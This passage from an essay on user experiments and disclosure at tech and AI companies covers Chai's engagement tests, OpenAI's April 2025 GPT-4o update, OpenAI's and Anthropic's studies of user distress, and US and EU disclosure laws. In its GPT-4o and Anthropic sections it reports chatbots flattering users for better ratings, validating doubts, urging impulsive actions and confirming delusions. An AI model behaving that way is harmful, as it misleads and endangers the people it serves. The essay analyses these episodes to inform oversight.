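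Researchers can also run tests openly in online discussions. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* that a bot increased the variety of arguments people made even when the researchers disclosed that it was AI. Gilardi's department at the University of Zurich helped fund the work.

These designs can't reproduce a setting in which people have no reason to be on guard. Study participants expect some manipulation, read the whole message because that is their task, and are often paid. On a real forum, people skip most comments, and a stranger's painful story is persuasive in large part because readers assume the stranger exists. A study whose participants have consented also can't show how long a network of fake accounts lasts before a platform finds it, or how the discovery affects a community's trust.

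Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked strangers to try to change their mind. Even though they didn't know an AI was replying, they were probably more open to persuasion than someone who meets a political argument under a cooking video. The Zurich team didn't ask for consent because it wanted realistic conditions, but its audience was still unusually willing.

A standing panel of volunteers could close some of the remaining gap, since many of them would have stopped watching for false or AI-written comments by the time one appeared. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested asking the forum's members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, or setting up a separate forum with rules that allow them. The reader expected the members to refuse and the new forum to attract too few people, but said that making the research harder was no reason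 to skip asking.

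## 2022 to 2026: what AI companies test on users and what they report

The Zurich researchers had to post AI-written messages covertly in a forum, but people open a chatbot company's app to read such messages. The company runs A/B tests of its models on these users and records how often each group presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which reply people prefer when shown two, and how much they use the app afterwards.

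Social networks do much the same with their feeds. Chatbot companies can also train the next model on the ratings, so that it writes more of what users rated highly. Users then help shape the product as well as measure it, though probably few think of a thumbs-up that way.

### Chai's engagement tests

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company got people to talk for longer and come back more often. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies. A smaller model, trained on past conversations, scored each draft by how likely the user was to keep talking, or not to press the button that asks for a different reply. The user saw only the highest-scoring draft.

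Chai tested each scoring model on randomly chosen users, usually for twelve hours. The best ones went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One 30-day test compared three scoring models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
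| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best model would have raised that to 13%. The model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so a company that wanted users to return would have picked the wrong model if it had tracked only conversation length. Chai also deliberately slowed its chatbot and found that one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

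Irvine and colleagues assume that people stay because they find the replies captivating. Some may stay because they are lonely or have trouble stopping, and none of the paper's measures (conversation length, requests for another reply, star ratings and return visits) could distinguish them from satisfied users.

Outsiders can check this work better than most company research, because Chai said it had released all the anonymised conversations behind the paper. However, people may still be recognisable from an intimate conversation after their names are removed. The paper needed checking, since it has an "X" in several places where a result should be and still contains a reminder to discuss a hypothesis.

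Chai continued to publish its tests on users. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) again compares chatbots on live users, this time by the average time each visitor spends. A company that sells entertainment has little reason to hide evidence that its product is hard to stop using, at least until someone considers that harmful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

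OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies and scoring each reply on several measures, such as correctness, safety and how much users like it. The weight given to each measure affects which replies training favours. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for liking, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two measures count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

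OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Staff who try out each model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were more worried about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. An A/B test on a small number of users seemed to show that people liked it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than its testers' impressions and launched the model.

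By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong with GPT-4o's behavior. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the relevant passages, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the "vibe checks" (Willison 2025).

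Seven months later, The New York Times published an investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that added a commercial motive. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, which the Times describes as too eager to keep the conversation going. The team was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among its test measures but says only that users liked the model. Both versions may be true, but return rates are much closer to what Chai was trying to maximise than how much users liked the model.

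The problem began before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders were already getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder's summary says the reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or which version of the model made a difference.

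OpenAI had run an experiment that could have helped with that question. Its A/B test randomly gave some people a more sycophantic model and others a less sycophantic one. But the published account omits the number of users, the length of the test, the size of any difference and any discussion of whether the users knew they were in a test, so outsiders have only the company's word that users liked the new model.

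The test may have been too small to reveal serious harm, but a larger one would have been easy to run. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a group of 10,000, that is 15 people. If a new model raised the number to 22, nobody could tell the increase from chance. By the rule of thumb from the comment box example, detecting it reliably would take about 43,000 people per group, which is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. But OpenAI would also have had to count the people showing these signs, and the April test measured thumbs ratings and visits instead.

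OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and would sometimes add an early testing phase that users could choose to join. It did not promise to publish its A/B test results.

### The trial with MIT

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a chatbot trial that met most of the demands critics had made of Facebook in 2014. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who gave informed consent and received $100 for completing the study. An outside review board approved it, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

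The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, though many talked for less. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the same level of use, people given either voice ended up 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than people given text, on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These advantages faded among people who used it longer each day.

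People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This was the finding most obviously relevant to ChatGPT's business. But participants largely chose how long to talk, so heavy use might have made people lonely or loneliness might have led to heavy use. The averages are also weak evidence about the heaviest users of the real product, because participants spent just over five minutes a day on the task, and the most active one averaged under 28 minutes.

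The trial's larger gap is that every participant used a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly among participants overall, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can show which kind of ChatGPT is better for people, but not whether they would be better off without it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows that such a comparison was feasible, since it assigned people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. Facebook's deactivation studies had made a similar comparison and produced some of the company's most awkward results.

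Outsiders can compare the plan with the paper and read the instructions behind the two voices and the daily topics. OpenAI also gave MIT the conversations after removing identifying details. That put the academics in a stronger position than those in the 2020 election project, who had to rely on Meta's staff to analyse individual data.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by much the same team, covers ordinary users. The team used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, collected 4,076 survey responses, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral ways, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The team published its instructions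 to the software but did not store the conversations for the study, so nobody can rerun the analysis on the same material.

The two papers also show why it matters whether a company publishes experiments or only observations. In an early sample of ordinary conversations, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text chats were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, though part of the reason may be that the trial assigned many of the topics. Without the trial, readers could naturally have concluded that voice makes people emotional.

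Phang and colleagues also warned that an AI could use flattery and mirroring to win better ratings from users. Weeks later, OpenAI shipped a model that did something very similar. OpenAI said that its published research on mirroring and emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures that a company worried about its image might have withheld. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of three kinds of trouble. It also reports how often clinicians judged answers from a new version of GPT-5 and from GPT-4o undesirable in difficult conversations.

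| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% fewer |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% fewer |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% fewer |

Çelebi (2025) points out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that the second row amounts to over a million people a week, because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. This does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal, since many people have such thoughts and some of them use ChatGPT.

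OpenAI warns that the figures could change materially as its methods improve, because rare events are hard to count. For example, suppose that 800,000 of 800 million users discuss suicide plans, and that the software finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, the estimate is about 0.13%. For the same users, wrongly flagging one in 1,000 would raise the estimate to 0.18%.

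Nobody outside OpenAI can determine which error rate is right, because only OpenAI has the conversations. It also wrote the definitions and designed the tests. The clinicians provide some independent judgement, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI says the update cut the rate of poor answers in real use by 65% to 80%, but the announcement doesn't give the earlier rate. A 70% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 15% or from 1% to 0.3%, which would mean very different things for a million people.

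Some of the figures were unflattering. On OpenAI's hardest mental health conversations, the version of GPT-5 released in August behaved as intended only 27% of the time, against 92% for the new version. Disclosing this failure was better than staying silent, but OpenAI did so together with the repair, and it is easier for a company to be candid about a problem when it has a solution to report.

The work changed how OpenAI approves its models. The company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. In April, by its own account, the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users and dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. No comparable test covered a model's influence on an ordinary user's feelings.

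### Anthropic's study of conversations that weaken judgement

Anthropic published a study in January 2026 of how its chatbot, Claude, might harm users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment. By this they mean that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's true values, the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

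One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% showed moderate or severe potential of some kind. Some users cut people off or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

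Some of the results reflect badly on Anthropic's own products. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when the company released new Claude models. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models were responsible, since the people who give ratings may also have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had likewise learned in April 2025 that people can like a model that is bad for them. A scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

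Anthropic published its instructions to the rating model, so other researchers can try them on conversations that people donate. Those researchers can't check the reported rates, because the original conversations remain private and even the examples in the paper are AI-written summaries. Anthropic did compare the model's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

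The study is also purely observational, so it can't distinguish people whom Claude led into a conspiracy theory from people who already believed one, although it finds that users usually sought the validation and then built on it. OpenAI's estimates have the same limitation. Apart from Chai's papers, the companies' studies of real users count troubling conversations, and the one randomised trial of well-being used paid volunteers. Companies constantly run randomised comparisons of models on live users, but the larger ones keep the results private.

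### Staff accounts of withheld findings

The clearest accusation that an AI company has held back unwelcome results concerns the economy, not users' feelings or beliefs. In December 2025, four people told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of the economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message of growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the WIRED report at length.

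After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent staff a memo, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* summarises the memo as urging OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. In response to the report, OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

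Kwon's point is reasonable for a company that is causing the changes it studies, but it also gives managers a respectable reason to delay a paper until there is good news to go with it. October's figures on distress had come out that way. The anonymous sources described a change of attitude, not a particular suppressed result on users' well-being, so their account is suggestive evidence at most. The case resembles Project Mercury more than the emotional contagion scandal, because the difficulty was what the research might find, and nobody had complained about how the economists treated their subjects.

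Other departures are harder to interpret. Sharma left Anthropic weeks after the disempowerment paper came out. Sharma's farewell message, quoted in Tech Brew (2026), mentioned constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", which is too vague to count as evidence about publishing. The same week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and compared its path to Facebook's. Hitzig wrote that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", and that the company was building a business that might lead it to abandon its promises. OpenAI says that it will label advertisements and that they won't influence answers. Even if it keeps both promises, advertising gives it a stronger reason to measure success by how long users stay and how often they return, as Chai did and as the Times says OpenAI had already begun to do.

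### Research as evidence in court

After the March 2026 verdicts against Meta, commentators quickly drew lessons for AI companies. Vanian wrote that researchers' work "can become a liability". National CIO Review added that AI companies may focus more on technical questions about their models and less on how the models affect people, especially children. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* told company lawyers that every internal debate over features meant to engage users is now potential evidence.

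AI companies are probably more exposed to lawsuits than Meta was. Section 230 protects platforms only over other people's posts, and platforms use it to get lawsuits dismissed before discovery, when the other side can demand internal documents. That did not work in the Meta cases, and Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) argues that "discovery is where the cases were won". A chatbot writes its own messages, so legal experts cited in Olson's *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (2026) don't expect Section 230 to protect its maker at all. The $42 billion includes a $17 billion settlement that Meta reached with US states in August 2026 over teenagers' mental health. OpenAI, Google and the companion app Character.AI already face wrongful death and consumer safety suits, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*.

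The hypothetical company deciding whether to study its users' moods had a 50% chance of exposure if it hid a finding of harm. Suppose the chance is 80% for an AI company. Hiding the finding is then worth -22 instead of -10, while publishing is still worth -8 and not doing the study is still worth 0. Easier access to internal documents therefore makes hiding a finding worse for the company, but it doesn't make doing the study more attractive than skipping it.

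Ignorance of harm is less safe for a chatbot company than for a social media company. A person whom Instagram harmed can't easily reconstruct what appeared in their feed years ago, but a ChatGPT user often still has the whole conversation, and the company may have it too. If a model encouraged someone's delusion, the transcript can prove it even if no researcher looked for such cases. A company that had the transcripts and chose not to read them might have trouble persuading a jury that it couldn't have known.

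The threat of lawsuits has not so far stopped the larger companies from publishing estimates of harm. But OpenAI's estimates and Anthropic's study both came out before the verdicts of March 2026. Whether the companies publish similar figures after the verdicts will be a better test of the warning that lawsuits discourage publication.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

AI companies are repeating part of the social media pattern. They constantly test their products on users who don't know which version they have, and publish very few of the results. They are more open about studies of volunteers and about overall counts. But there is little sign that they learned this caution from anger at experiments themselves. OpenAI publicly described its A/B tests of ChatGPT at the height of the sycophancy episode, apparently without expecting the tests to cause offence. People who say the company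 has become more guarded attribute the change to the findings rather than the experiments.

Anyone can also open a chatbot and test how it behaves, which was never true of Facebook's ranking system. A researcher with a modest budget can recruit volunteers and run a trial without the company's permission, as in the Replika study. That makes it harder for a company to hide a change as obvious as the flattery of April 2025.

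The effects of chatbots on people are much harder to observe than those of social media. Many social media posts were public, so researchers could follow arguments and rumours, and friends could often see when someone was sliding into a conspiracy theory. Usually no one else sees a person's conversations with a chatbot. A company can justify keeping this data closed because few users would want strangers to read their chats, but keeping it closed also prevents outsiders from checking the company.

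Companies could release much more without exposing anyone's conversations. For the April test, OpenAI could publish the number of people in each group and the share who returned each day. If it still has both groups' chats, it could also run its later software for detecting distress and attachment on them and publish the results. These figures would fit in a short table and identify no one. They would be the first public evidence from a randomised comparison of whether a more flattering ChatGPT harmed its ordinary users.

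## 2019 to 2026: laws and proposals to make user experiments public

OpenAI chose how much to reveal about its April 2025 test, as Facebook had with its news experiment. Since 2019, lawmakers in Washington, Minnesota and Brussels have tried to give companies less choice about what they disclose.

Whether a rule reduces secrecy depends largely on which experiments it covers. The invented company with a mood experiment did slightly better by withholding the results (8) than by publishing them (7). Suppose asking for consent loses the company 4 through delay and fewer participants. Consent would also cut the risk of a backlash against a published study from 5% to 2%, and halve the loss if a hidden study is exposed.

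| Rule | Experiment and publish | Experiment and withhold |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 7 | 8 |
| Consent, only for research meant for publication | 6 | 8 |
| Consent, for every experiment | 6 | 5 |
| Disclosure of every large experiment | 7 | Illegal |

A consent rule that covers only publishable research gives a company more reason to stay silent than to publish, unless obtaining consent costs less than 2. Extending the rule to every experiment favours publishing, because the company then pays for consent whether or not it publishes. A duty to disclose removes the choice, provided someone can catch a company that breaks it.

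### The DETOUR Act

In April 2019, Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), or DETOUR Act, in the U.S. Senate. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments "except with the informed consent of each user involved". Accepting a general service agreement would not have counted as consent, so users' agreement to Facebook's Data Use Policy, cited as informed consent in the company's emotional contagion paper, would not have been enough.

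The bill's definition of these experiments included the study of people's "overt or observable actions", which describes nearly every A/B test. Read literally, the bill would have required consent from all two million people in the comment box test. It would also have let an association of companies list harmless changes, such as different layouts or text, but that clause was about manipulative and addictive design, and it is unclear whether it would have relaxed the consent rule.

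Companies would also have had to tell users and the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement or "product conversion", which roughly means turning visitors into customers. They would not have had to disclose the results, so Facebook could have announced that it had varied the emotional tone of 689,003 people's feeds without publishing what it found. Announcing an experiment while it is still running could also spoil it.

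Finally, each company would have had to set up a review board with the power to approve, change or reject its behavioural research. The company would have chosen the members, then given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) their names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would have written rules to protect their independence. Even so, Sen. Mark Warner (2023) described the board in a later version as an "internal Independent Review Board", and being internal is in some tension with being independent. Facebook's own reviewers were internal too, but the company did not have to tell a regulator who they were or how they could stop a project.

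The second version of the bill, introduced in December 2021, died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB3330* (2021). The next version, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (July 2023), was much narrower and required consent only for research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". It also let people withdraw later and required companies to delete data they had collected without consent.

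The new definition doesn't cover the comment box, but it makes the law depend on the company's purpose. A staff psychologist who hides cheerful posts to see whether sadness spreads would need everyone's consent, but a product manager who hides the same posts to see whether people visit more often could argue that the test was about visits and didn't need consent. The Common Rule has the same weakness, because it also places the heavier burden on the person who writes down a scientific question. The new definition probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's April 2025 test, since the company was looking for a model that people liked and came back to. It wouldn't have covered the voting and job-contact experiments either, because they weren't about emotions.

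The 2023 bill also treated consent from anyone under 17 as invalid and had no provision for parental consent. It would therefore have banned large platforms from running emotional experiments on younger teenagers. This would have protected them from some bad experiments, but it would also have blocked a careful trial of whether a gentler feed makes them less anxious.

American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected to the broader wording because it "massively extends current FTC authority". None of the three versions became law, and *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, lists the 2023 bill as defunct. The bill's failure matters particularly for AI because its definition of an online service was broad enough to include a chatbot with 100 million users, while the laws that passed in Minnesota and the EU fit chatbots poorly.

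### Minnesota's list of experiments

Minnesota went further than Congress in one respect, by requiring results. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must describe on its website "all product experiments that have been conducted on 1,000 or more users", including each version it tested. The law passed in 2024 and took effect on 1 July 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, told the paper that companies had been testing addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret".

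A former Facebook employee who helped design the law explained its purpose in The Boston Globe's *Surgeon General wants social media limits* (2024). The writer, who had helped produce dozens of internal reports on the News Feed's algorithms in four years at the company, thought making internal data public was particularly valuable.

This duty applies whatever the experiment was for and whether or not the company wants to publish a paper, so withholding should lose its advantage. But the results a platform must post concern only how much people viewed or engaged with three kinds of content:

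- content that users say is of high or low quality;
- content that fits or goes against the preferences users have expressed;
- content that breaks the platform's rules.

The law does not require companies to report effects on mood, sleep, loneliness or voting. If it had existed in 2012, Facebook would have had to reveal that it was withholding positive and negative posts, but not how this changed users' emotional words. The withholding was most of what angered people two years later. The law would probably also have covered LinkedIn's experiments, because it counts recommended profiles as content, but LinkedIn could have left out who got a job.

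The first two kinds of content also depend on the platform asking users what they think. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions*, time spent on a post does not count as an expressed preference, so a platform that never asks users what they want to see may have nothing to report about whether it showed them that.

The law doesn't define "product experiment", and the clause sets no deadline for posting one. A "user" is somebody located in Minnesota, so the threshold seems to be 1,000 people in the state. Minnesota has about 1.7% of the US population, so an experiment spread evenly across the country would need nearly 60,000 Americans to reach the threshold. Most tests on a large platform would still qualify, because detecting small effects requires large groups.

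Search engines are exempt, so the law doesn't apply to the tens of thousands of tests Google and Bing run each year. It probably doesn't apply to chatbots either. The law covers services where people create, share and view one another's content for a substantial social purpose, and a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't fit that description. An app with a public feed of users' chats might be covered.

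The trade group NetChoice (2025), whose members include Meta and Google, sued the day before the law took effect. It argues that the state is forcing companies to speak, taking their trade secrets without compensation, and demanding data from all over the world. The complaint about worldwide data applies better to another part of the law, which requires usage statistics on "all platform account holders", since the experiments clause is about users in Minnesota. The complaint that the law is vague seems stronger. Jane Kirtley, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that such challenges have succeeded before. A company could reasonably ask whether a gradual launch to 5% of users is a product experiment.

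The trade secret objection also has some merit. Competitors can already see the changes a platform launches, but a full list of tests would also show them which changes failed, so they could avoid repeating them. NetChoice's Paul Taske also warned that publishing algorithms could help bad actors. That concern is more serious for the law's requirement that platforms explain how they rank posts than for a summary of last year's tests.

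The judge had still not ruled on 29 April 2026, according to MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026). By then NetChoice had filed a second suit, against a Minnesota law that requires health warnings on social media, and a federal court had paused a similar Colorado law. Courts may be more willing to block a law that dictates a company's warnings than one that requires facts about the company's own tests, but the disclosure law could well be blocked too. The Minnesota Legislature evidently means to keep the disclosure law, since its *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* leaves the experiments clause unchanged and adds a duty, from July 2027, to explain how platforms estimate users' ages.

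The Minnesota Legislature's *Enforcement Authority* (2024) allows only the attorney general to enforce the law, so users cannot sue under it. It is unclear whether any platform has posted the list of experiments the law requires. The attorney general will find it hard to tell whether a list is complete without knowing which experiments took place.

Minnesota's law could also be a real burden for small firms. It applies to any platform with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state (Minnesota Legislature, *Scope; Exclusions*). A platform with about 600,000 American users would meet that threshold if its users were distributed across the states in proportion to population. The DETOUR Act's threshold was 100 million users.

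The largest platforms' lists would be hard to review because of their length. If a platform ran 100,000 experiments a year, a person who spent two minutes on each would need more than 3,300 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A company could hide an experiment on mood among thousands of button tests without breaking the law. Software could sort the list, but only if the descriptions were specific enough.

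### Researchers' access to data in the European Union

The EU lets approved outside researchers request data from platforms under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, but it doesn't require platforms to publish their experiments. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already publicly visible on a platform, and those who meet stricter conditions can apply for data that is not public.

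The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out how the second route works. Vetted researchers are to get access to data that helps them study systemic risks in the EU, or whether platforms' measures against those risks work. The regulation's examples of data they can request include data from trials of features that a platform has not yet launched, such as "the results of A/B tests". Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported that the rules came into force on 29 October 2025.

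The law covers A/B tests, though some cases are uncertain. The examples are in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how regulators read the rules but doesn't create a duty by itself. They mention tests of new features but not, for instance, experiments run on the existing feed out of scientific curiosity. They are only examples, though, and a study of whether a platform harms public health could make a good case for access to either kind.

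An application goes through several steps:

1. The researchers show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project and can keep the data secure. They disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established normally has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
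3. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request, for example because it doesn't have the data.
4. The regulator decides on what terms the researchers get access. It can make them work on a secure system that the data never leaves.

Commercial concerns can lead to tighter security and are not automatically a reason to refuse researchers access to data. Tighter security is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, and it also helps protect privacy. A table of averages reveals nothing about any one person, but researchers need individual records to find out whether a few people had a much worse week, and they shouldn't be able to take those records away with them.

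Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA* welcomed the clause on A/B tests in a draft and predicted that platforms would fight it on privacy or intellectual property grounds. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research in December 2025. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so much of the work falls on the Irish regulator.

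A harder problem is that researchers have to know what to ask for, because the data catalogue that platforms must publish doesn't have to be complete. Nobody outside Facebook could have requested the results of the 2012 news experiment without first hearing that it existed. Under Minnesota's law, the public should learn that an experiment took place, but not how it affected people's well-being. A researcher could in principle find an experiment on a Minnesota list and then request the full results in Europe, if the experiment bears on a risk in the EU.

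Researchers could change a company's incentives even if they rarely exposed hidden experiments. In the hypothetical mood experiment, the company is better off publishing unless the chance of exposure is below 1.5%. If researchers exposed 2% of hidden experiments, publishing would be the better choice.

The promise to publish also means that vetted researchers don't need the company's permission. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent researchers had previously depended on close collaboration with platforms or worked in a legal grey zone, risking retaliation. The outside academics in the 2020 election project could publish because Meta had agreed. But they also got Meta to run new experiments, whereas Article 40 gives access only to data that a platform already holds.

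The law applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. In July 2025, Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* named Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and X among the companies covered, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company known mainly for a chatbot. Researchers could arguably ask about a chatbot built into a designated service, such as a social network. The law would cover ChatGPT's A/B tests only if the Commission designated ChatGPT or a part of it.

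### What regulators can demand

A regulator can also demand the documents itself. The FTC can order companies to report on their practices even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking, among other things, how they test for harm to children. In 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

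These powers can reach an AI company's internal tests, which Minnesota's law probably can't. But the documents go to the agency, which can't legally publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. In December 2020 the FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies about how they used people's data. Its staff report, published almost four years later, mostly described the companies as a group, so readers couldn't look up what any one company had learned from its experiments.

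This kind of inquiry makes it riskier for a company to hide a finding from the government, but users don't necessarily learn anything from it. It also gives the company's lawyers another reason to keep uncomfortable results from being written down.

### Registers, delays and outside boards

The United States already requires public registration of many trials of drugs and medical devices, and their sponsors must usually report results within a year of finishing. Under a similar register for user experiments, companies would list each large experiment before it began, with its size, the change being tested and the outcomes they planned to measure, and would add the results later. Outsiders could then calculate what share of these experiments is published, which is now unknown. The register would include tests that nobody planned to publish, which a register enforced only by journals would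 leave out.

The main design problem is deciding which experiments a register should include. A rule covering every test would produce the very long list that Minnesota may get. A company could avoid a rule covering tests that measure mood or well-being by not measuring them. A safer rule would go by the number of people in the test and what the company changes, such as the order of posts in a feed or the way a chatbot replies to someone in distress. The company could then leave a test of a larger comment box off the register, but would have to list a test of a more flattering chatbot even if it recorded only thumbs-up ratings.

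Companies could also send results to a regulator at once and to the public after a delay of perhaps two years. Most product tests are of little use to a competitor by then. But people would learn about experiments late, as Facebook's users did about the emotional contagion experiment, and a delay could hide an experiment on voters until after the next election. The regulator would therefore need enough staff to read the results and the power to publish them early if they suggested serious harm.

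Outside review boards can stop a bad experiment, which a register can't, and they have more reason to do so than a company's own reviewers. But a board that meets in private doesn't inform the public, and one that reviews only joint projects with academics would encourage companies to work without them. To avoid both problems, a board would have to review sensitive product tests as well and publish at least a short account of each decision.

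Rights to publish, agreed before a study starts, have the best record of these ideas. Meta's election project produced findings on people's emotions that the company might not have chosen to release, while Project Mercury, which Meta controlled, stopped after a pilot. But companies enter such agreements only when they want to. A government could require the agreements in exchange for benefits such as public research money or faster regulatory approval, but it would be hard to make a company collaborate in good faith.

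### Protecting published research in court

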